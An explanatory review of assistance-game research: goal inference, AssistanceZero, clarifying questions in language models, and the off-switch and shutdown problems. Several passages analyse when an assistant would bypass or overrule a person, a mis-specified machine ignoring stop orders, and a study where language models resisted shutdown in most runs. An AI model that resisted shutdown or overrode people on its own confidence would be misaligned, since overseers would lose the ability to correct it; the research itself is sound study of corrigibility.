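Inverse reinforcement learning, in its original form, models the person as acting alone while the machine observes. In an assistance game, the person knows that the machine is observing and can choose actions partly to communicate with it, so the machine can interpret those actions as messages.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much difference this can make. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add the third before the robot adds the fourth. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the low shape, and the robot initially assigns it a probability of 0.25.

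A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wanted the low shape would certainly put the next block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape might start with either block, so would put it at the side half the time. When the person puts a block at the side, the probability of the low shape rises only to

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

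The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot concludes that the tall shape is the goal and finishes it. Either way, the person can't get the low shape, and this holds whenever the robot's starting probability for it is below one third. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a person who never makes a mistake.

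Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that assumes the person has considered how the first robot would react. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, while a block at the side might mislead the robot. The new robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and raises that shape's probability to 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the entire game if each goal has its own signals and giving the signal carries no penalty for the person. The computation time grows only in proportion to the product of the number of goals, the number of actions the person has and the number the robot has.

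The proof applies to perfectly rational people who reason about the robot's reasoning. Someone who wanted the tall shape but absent-mindedly began with the side block would get the low one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot still gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for people who have learned what the signals mean, since they can get either shape. So far, the evidence is the block example rather than a trial with human builders.

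### AssistanceZero

Most assistance games don't have such signals. To solve one, a machine has to plan while uncertain about the goal and consider how each action might change what it will know later. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a type of problem that is intractable in general. Before 2025, most of the games researchers had solved were tiny, with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

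Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, built a much larger game in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. The person and assistant work in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block (counting air), which allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The houses come from a collection people built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some back for testing. Some help requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging the foundations once the person has marked their outline, but decorating the house requires a lot.

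Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. Without the blueprint, it learned to do almost nothing. They attribute this to the rewards being too noisy, since the rewards also depended on the person's actions and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern for PPO to learn was that placing blocks tends to lose points.

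The PPO assistant initially built none of the house. Several adjustments raised its share to 7 per cent, including rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that with this reward the task is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of planning that simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score. In Minecraft, the assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks will earn points, so the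 network has to predict both. It has four outputs, or "heads":

- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant
- a value head, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a goal head, which gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- a human-action head, which predicts what the person will do next.

In each simulated future, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predictions, and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals. For instance, if the goal head gives a probability of 0.7 that a position should hold brick, putting brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After each batch of practice games, the policy head learns to copy the search's choices, and the other heads learn from what actually happened and from the true blueprints.

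With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the person's actions fell from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the improvement doesn't come from extra computation while the assistant is helping. A version of the network that couldn't remember earlier steps gave almost no help.

#### Choosing a model of the person

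An assistant that practises with a simulated person may learn habits that are useless with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight models of human behaviour. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible. These predicted real people's actions badly and worked far too fast, finishing at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. Three models imitated recordings of five people playing a total of 18 games. They predicted the next action well, but their small errors accumulated, and after twenty minutes the best of them had finished 71 per cent of a house, compared with 95 per cent for real people.

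The remaining three models used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search so that the simulated person acts like a human player but still pursues the goal. The version trained on all the recordings finished 44 per cent of a house in five minutes and 91 per cent in twenty, close to the real figures. Overall, the piKL models also produced the best assistants, and the two reinforcement learning models produced the worst. This is direct evidence that assuming people are rational makes a machine less helpful, even when everyone can see exactly what they are trying to build.

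#### Results

Laidlaw and colleagues then used the best piKL model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants built with more familiar methods. One worked like autocomplete, acting only when it could predict the person's next action with confidence. The other was the same network, trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. This extra training corresponds to the supervised stage that comes before RLHF in language models.

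| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They also ran a study with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the blueprint. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its ability to learn from corrections impressed them most. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed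 the others.

These results show that a machine can solve a large assistance game well enough to be useful to real people. They are weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual way of training assistants, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF. They argue that RLHF doesn't fit the task, since raters would have to judge single actions and can't easily tell whether one step to the left is better than one step up. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak comparison, because it learned from only about nine recorded games from the expert, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as needed.

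The task also leaves out most of what makes preferences difficult. The blueprint is complete and fixed, and the assistant can't influence it. The designers had the correct blueprint for every house during training, but nobody has a comparable record of what people want from their lives.

### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible assistance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee. Russell is again a co-author.

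In this version of the game, the person and the assistant play T rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. At first they have no shared language, so they must work out what the person's actions mean as they play. This is difficult because the same action may have to both earn a reward and convey information to the assistant.

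Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, the difference between what the pair earned and a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ r(π_Hₜ, π_Aₜ; θₜ).

Here the maximum is over all pairs of policies, π_A is the assistant's policy, and both sums run over the T rounds. Searching through every pair is infeasible even in small games. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ pairs. The algorithms avoid this search by using a form of diminishing returns in the problem. The person's algorithm rarely changes policy, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when it does.

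With α = 1 − 1/e, total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of the best possible total. If the pair starts with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows only as fast as √T, which is close to the best achievable rate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 1 − 1/e, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

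So even with a cooperative person and a shared reward, in some games no practical method can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the ideal. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games can be much easier, like the block example. The positive result rests on strong assumptions. The person has to follow the prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do. The assistant finds out the reward after every round, whereas in the usual game it has to infer how well it is doing. And the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so the result doesn't cover a machine whose actions change what people want.

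### Language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train a language model in an assistance game. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant couldn't see the description and would be rewarded at the end of the conversation, so it would have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, since the judge would have a description of what the user really wanted. But the assistant could still learn to fool the judge.

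In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in nearly this way. They gave a simulated user an intention, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, and hid it from the assistant. Two other models that could see the intention scored each conversation, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to raise the score. The set-up has all the main parts of an assistance game, and Suh and colleagues cite AssistanceZero when they explain why the intention is hidden.

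The trained assistants differed only in the simulated user they had practised with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had typed to chatbots. In the test, 283 people did writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The one that had practised with the more realistic user beat it 58 per cent of the time. Using a larger model to play the role didn't help, probably because it made the simulated user more fluent without making it more like a person.

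As in Minecraft, success with real people depended on the human model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next piece of the hidden goal whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything else it should know. The assistant soon learned to ask little besides this vague question. The researchers had to make the simulated user stricter before the assistant would learn to ask about anything specific.

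A model can learn to ask good questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28 to 78 per cent. When it could ask no questions, it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better.

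The trained assistant also did better with people. In a study, 76 participants tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture, and the trained assistant produced closer matches than the untrained model. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained model, and finished sooner, though each question was about 21 words longer. However, the trained assistant did not learn the trade-off in Lena's kitchen, because its training reward did not penalize questions. When it could decide when to stop, it tended to stop too early.

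In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define the game's reward as the value of the final result, given the user's intention, minus the user's effort in reading questions, writing answers and dealing with mistakes. Their program, REVOIR, uses an existing language model, without training it to play the game, to list several things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the likely answers to a possible question and estimates how much better the assistant could do after hearing them. It asks the question only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort, the same calculation Lena's robot made.

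In a test of preparing meals for a simulated user, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It could draw on example users but had no training. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when the user could easily correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way, and they generally asked for clarification less often when they had more time to think. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested REVOIR with real users.

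Researchers have therefore trained a language model in what is essentially an assistance game, on a small scale. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lists five other recent studies that train assistants over several turns with simulated users. But none of the experiments described here trains a language model with AssistanceZero's combination of goal prediction and tree search, and none shows that an assistance game could replace RLHF in a leading model.

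All these methods assume that the user has a definite goal for the assistant to uncover, but *DiscoverLLM* (2026) argues that people often haven't formed one yet. Someone who asks for a logo may find out what they like only by looking at a few. The mathematics can partly allow for this. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which a robot helps a person choose repeatedly among options while the person is still learning which ones are rewarding. The person's early choices are partly experiments, so a robot that took them for settled preferences would draw the wrong conclusions.

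*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes an assistant that does without goals and tries to leave people with as many options as possible. When someone is writing a program, it fills in the longest stretch of text that it can predict with enough confidence and leaves the important decisions to the programmer. This avoids the risk of pursuing the wrong goal, but an assistant that doesn't guess what people want may not be able to help them much. The similarly cautious autocomplete assistant in Minecraft built about 2 per cent of the house.

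## Deference: when an uncertain machine accepts being switched off

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, but Russell expects one that is uncertain about people's preferences to allow it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a machine would accept being switched off. Their game, which Russell helped to design, is an assistance game reduced to a single decision.

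### Acting, stopping or asking

Suppose Clara's travel assistant finds an earlier flight home and could rebook her immediately. The assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to her liking the change, which would then be worth +10 to her. It gives a probability of 0.3 to her disliking it, perhaps because she has plans that afternoon, and the change would then be worth −10. The assistant's only aim is the best result for Clara, and it has three options:

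- rebook at once, without giving her a chance to stop it
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0
- propose the change and wait, so that Clara can either approve it or switch the assistant off.

Rebooking at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If Clara always approves changes she would like and rejects the others, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The assistant should therefore defer to her.

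Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the machine might have. Let U be the value of the action to the person and π(U) the probability that she lets it go ahead. The machine's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0},

which is 7 − 4 = 3 in Clara's case. If the person approves exactly when U is at least 0, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even if the assistant were 99 per cent sure that Clara would like the flight, deferring would yield 9.9 and acting 9.8.

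The result holds only if Clara's decision depends on what she wants. Suppose a power cut would stop the assistant half the time, whether or not the flight suited her. Waiting would then yield 2 on average, compared with 4 for acting immediately, so the assistant should act before the power fails. A machine that is certain of its objective can gain no more from Clara's veto than from a power cut.

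### Human error

Now suppose that Clara gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the change is good or bad for her. Deferring yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e.

At e = 0.3, deferring yields 4, the same as rebooking without asking, and at higher values of e the assistant does better by not asking. In general, if the assistant assigns the change a probability p > 1/2 of being good, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only when e < 1 − p, meaning Clara is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is.

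The direction of her errors matters too. Let a be the probability that she approves a change she would dislike, and r the probability that she rejects one she would like. Compared with acting at once, deferring gains

3(1 − a) − 7r.

If Clara approves everything, a is 1 and r is 0, so deferring yields 4, the same as acting, and the switch adds nothing. If she catches every bad change but also rejects half the good ones because she prefers to leave things as they are, the gain from deferring is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which gives the assistant a reason to bypass her. Excessive caution therefore weakens the assistant's incentive to defer. Excessive trust doesn't discourage it from asking permission but makes asking pointless, and a designer who checked only whether the assistant asks would miss this. Experiments on how readily people approve bad machine advice are thus very important for judging the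 value of oversight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but make random errors. In this model,

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)),

where a higher rationality parameter β means more reliable choices. (Their paper uses the inverse of this β.) With β = 0.2, Clara errs about 12 per cent of the time when the flight is worth ±10 to her and 45 per cent of the time when it is worth ±1. Most of her errors are about things that hardly matter, which favours deference. Real biases needn't be so convenient.

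If the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the probability of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules what the machine would have done alone. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random, like the power cut. The machine gains by deferring only if the first term is larger, which requires both real uncertainty about the action's value and a person whose approval depends on that value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics.

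Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

A machine can be too uncertain to be useful. An assistant that thought every flight equally likely to suit Clara wouldn't know which one to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, machines were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty strengthened their incentive to defer but made them less useful, especially when they had many options.

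### A mistaken model

So far, the assistant's probabilities have been correct. Suppose instead that it gives the earlier flight a probability of 0.95 of being good for Clara, when the evidence supports only 0.7, and that she errs 10 per cent of the time. The assistant calculates that acting yields 9 and deferring 8.5, so it rebooks without asking. In fact, acting yields 4 and deferring would have yielded 6. The assistant can also go wrong by misjudging Clara. If it correctly gives the flight a probability of 0.7 but believes that she errs 35 per cent of the time, it won't consult her, however good her judgement is.

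Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error makes a machine disregard an order to stop. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the earlier name for assistance games.) The error, which reverses a sign in the machine's reward function, has a probability of 0.1. Independently, there is a probability of 0.5 that the person's preferences make a certain plan disastrous, with a value of −50. A machine with the error scores the disaster as a success. It is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but every possibility it considers favours the plan, so the order makes no difference. The probability that both conditions hold is 0.05, which reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5, when the most it can earn is 2.

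Carey then adds a simple override that always shuts the machine down on command. The person can now achieve an expected value of 0.9, but a faulty machine may still have an incentive to avoid situations where the override applies. If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly equals what it would lose by shutting down, its choice depends on minor factors, such as whether keeping the switch is slightly inconvenient. Carey concludes that shutdown should rely on a small module that engineers can verify and that the machine has no incentive to remove, even when the rest of its design is wrong. He thinks such a system is possible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't provide one.

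This objection is serious because people most need an off switch when something else has failed. A guarantee that holds only if the prior, the reward function and the model of the person are all right is least useful in those cases.

A machine can also fail to learn what a person wants when its list of goals is correct. The block-building robot that assumed people were building alone never became confident that its partner wanted the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this can happen whenever every best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal.

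### Obedience and benefit

Some of the most useful criticism has come from Russell's own group. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. A machine that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. If its model is right, a machine that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that estimate does at least as well on average, and better if the person makes mistakes.

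The machine becomes less obedient as it learns, following fewer mistaken orders until it obeys only when the order is the best available action. Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

This confirms a common worry about Russell's proposal, that a machine will stop deferring once it has learned enough. In Clara's case, deferring is better only when e < 1 − p. When p is 0.7, the assistant should defer if she is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time. After years of watching her travel, it might reach a p of 0.99, and it would then defer only if she were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

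One reply is that a machine that has learned what Clara wants will overrule her only when doing so benefits her on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack a fact that she knows, such as that the airport is about to close. Clara's preferences can also change, so a well-designed assistant should never become certain of them. These are good reasons for a machine to remain uncertain, but they don't ensure that it will, and an observer can't easily tell a machine that has learned enough from one that is wrongly confident.

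Milli and colleagues tested what happens when a machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. If the assistant's model leaves out Clara's concern about carbon emissions, for example, it may treat her choice of the train as a mistake and book a flight. In their simulations, machines with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still learned to do better than machines that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines models that are too rich rather than too simple, and erring on the side of obedience for now.

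They also propose a trial period in which the machine obeys every order and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the machine keeps obeying. This helped in their simulations, but Carey points out that the check relies on other parts of the model. If the machine can't tell two actions apart, it may appear to predict the person perfectly while always carrying out the worse of the two.

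*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses the extreme case of a machine that treats its goal and its own competence as settled. Such a machine assigns no corrective value to human intervention, so a veto can only reduce the expected achievement of its goal. Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare wouldn't remove the problem, because it would rule out destroying people but not leaving them with a nominal veto that never has any effect. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses if the machine is genuinely uncertain, its uncertainty is well calibrated and the person is rational enough.

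### When each side knows something different

In the original game, Clara knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. In practice, the assistant might know about a coming storm that Clara hasn't heard about, while she has plans it doesn't know about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such private information can make it best for a machine to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

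In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

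Not running the code has a value of 0. If the machine always waits for permission, the person should approve only on version 2.0, for an expected value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The machine does best by running old code immediately and asking only about new code, which the person again approves only on version 2.0. The expected value is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Acting alone on old code works better because the possible harm is small and the person can then assume that every request is about new code.

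Garber and colleagues prove that there is a best plan in which the machine always defers if the person knows everything the machine knows, and one in which it never defers if the machine knows everything the person knows. They also find that giving the person more information, or restricting what the machine can see, can make the machine defer less. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect, although it never lowers the best achievable value.

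If the machine can communicate everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. This is a theoretical argument for machines that can explain what they have observed, but it assumes that the person can absorb all of it and reason about it without error. The original theorem applies less as machines have more information that people can't follow.

### Misleading answers

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the theorem also needs strong assumptions about how machines make decisions. The usual explanation for deference is that information is valuable. The statistician I. J. Good supported this with a proof that free information can't make a decision worse on average for someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update their probabilities correctly. But a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can have reason to avoid information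 because it might be misleading. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for errors in its own reasoning. Neth shows that the possibility of such errors can also make it rational to refuse free information.

Neth's other objection applies even to an ideal reasoner. He adapts Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking at once yields 40 on average. If Alice misreports her preference with probability e, deferring yields

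0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e.

The assistant should stop deferring when e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The limit is low because a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so the assistant loses far more when Alice wrongly refuses than when she wrongly approves.

The example also shows that deferring is different from learning, because a machine that defers has to accept the answer. Suppose Clara errs 35 per cent of the time, so that deferring yields 3.5 and acting 4. If she rejects the earlier flight, the probability that it was good for her falls from 0.7 to

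(0.7 × 0.35) / (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65) ≈ 0.56.

The assistant's best guess is still that she would like the flight. If it were free to decide after hearing her refusal, it would rebook her anyway.

Neth accepts that a machine with a reasonable prior shouldn't defer to someone whose answers are unreliable. But Russell proposed uncertain machines because people can't write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior may be just as hard. Neth also argues that even occasional failures matter because one could be irreversible. He uses another of Russell's examples, in which a machine finds a way to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

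However, high stakes can make deference more likely. Suppose a plan has a 0.99 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.01 probability of being worth −500. Acting has an expected value of 4.9, while deferring to someone who errs with probability e has an expected value of 9.9 − 14.9e. The machine should therefore defer unless she errs more than about a third of the time, even though it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good. This is somewhat reassuring about the orange sky, but only if the machine recognises how bad the result might be. Neth is right that the theorem doesn't guarantee deference in general. It provides an incentive whose strength designers can calculate for a particular machine and person, which is much weaker than the word "provably" suggests.

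### Incomplete preferences and a rule for shutdown

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuild the game so that the machine has to learn from data. The person first states her preferences between options. The machine uses them to estimate her utility function and decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. As in the original game, deferring is never worse if she is fully rational. If she makes mistakes, the machine will defer only if it represents its uncertainty about her preferences. The earlier paper *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached the same conclusion but left open how that conclusion depends on the prior.

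Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Three machines that kept a range of possibilities deferred in some cases. They calculated the range in different ways but made similar decisions.

If asking Clara has a value of −1, as asking Lena did in her kitchen, deferring yields 6 − 10e, and the assistant should stop asking at an error rate of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with any penalty for asking, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

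Benavoli and colleagues also consider incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank two options. Suppose Clara has to choose between an earlier flight, which gives her an evening with her children, and a later one, which lets her finish important work. If she can't compare them but has to pick one, she may choose differently on different days. A machine that assumes she can rank everything will treat these reversals as errors and give her judgement less weight. Developers create this problem when they train language models on forced choices between two answers. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't choose and having the machine represent their preferences with several utility functions.

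This is a good proposal because it prevents a machine from mistaking a real conflict of values for incompetence. But it doesn't help with ordinary human mistakes, such as approving a booking without reading it.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues go further and give the person's instruction absolute priority. In ordinary utility theory, a large enough benefit can outweigh almost anything, including an order to stop. Under their proposal, the machine would first compare options by whether each one obeys the shutdown instruction, and would consider other benefits only to break ties. An option that obeys, scored (1, 0), would beat one that disobeys, scored (0, 1,000,000). Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lesser value adds up to the greater one.

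Such a rule would make shutdown independent of Clara's error rate. But the off-switch result was attractive largely because deference followed from the machine's uncertainty and needed no special rule, and adding one loses that advantage. Taken strictly, the rule would also make a machine give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in the probability of obeying. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to learn from preference data, since whether people want a machine to shut down depends on what they have just told it.

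### How hard is the shutdown problem?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether researchers have shown that it is hard to build a competent machine that would shut down on request before causing a catastrophe. Among other arguments, it criticizes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it stays on will try to prevent its shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

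Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would like to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. Clara's assistant can do the same. Before she says anything, it expects a value of 4 from rebooking and 0 from switching off. If she errs 10 per cent of the time and tells it to stop, the probability that the flight is good for her falls to

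(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21,

and the expected value of rebooking falls to about −5.9. The assistant now prefers to be off.

This argument repeats the off-switch argument and has the same limits. If Clara errs 35 per cent of the time, her request isn't enough to change the assistant's preference. Thorstad thinks an emphatic warning of catastrophe would persuade most machines that care at all about people, and that anyone who expects otherwise needs to explain why. That is a fair demand, but it leaves open whether developers can reliably build machines that care about people and interpret such warnings correctly.

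Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, shows that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations if every reward function that fits the training data is equally likely. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise better than this assumption implies, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Thorstad also warns that solutions to the shutdown problem can make machines less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins in a simple grid and can extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent usually extends it to collect more coins. A neutral agent chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long one offers, so it collects fewer on average. But its neutrality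 doesn't depend on anyone's judgement being reliable, and that dependence is the main weakness of deference based on uncertainty.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

The off-switch result applies to a machine that pursues the person's good, represents its uncertainty about what that is, and treats her decision to stop it as evidence. Today's language models aren't designed to meet these conditions. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind most of them, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. In RLHF, developers typically train a reward model to give each answer a single score, then train the language model to score highly. This method is closer to the standard model than to an assistance game. The single score is also the kind of estimate that never led to deference in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations.

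A language model might still learn to defer during training. In the most detailed study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

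Thorstad takes these results as weak evidence of danger, since they come from one harmless task and mostly concern one model. They are also weak evidence that language models defer for Russell's reasons. The effect of explaining the shutdown fits the idea that a request carries information. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted more often when the permission to shut down appeared in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. A machine that treated instructions as evidence of what people want would have no obvious reason to give less weight to those that normally take precedence. When a language model stops on request, the simplest explanation is that its training rewarded following instructions. Developers therefore can't use the off-switch theorem to predict how the model will behave when its instructions conflict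 or the situation is unlike its training.

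## Learning what people want from behaviour that contains mistakes

Clara's assistant could decide whether to defer to her only because it knew how often she was wrong. A real machine would have to infer this from her behaviour, which would require distinguishing her mistakes from her preferences. In Russell's chess example, a machine that assumed the players were perfectly rational would interpret the loser's blunder as a wish to lose.

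People blunder at chess because the game is too complex for them to work out. Russell points out that the same mental limits make people organise what they do in layers. Someone writing an essay commits to the essay, then to an introduction, then to a sentence, without ever comparing all the possible sequences of words. If she spends an hour on one paragraph, a machine has to identify which of these goals she is pursuing before it can judge whether she is pursuing it badly.

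### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Machines that learn from behaviour usually allow for mistakes with Boltzmann rationality, the model from the off-switch game. In its general form, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

Here β is the rationality parameter, Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and the sum runs over the available actions a′. If A is 1 unit better than B, the person picks A half the time when β is 0, 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking A approaches 100 per cent.

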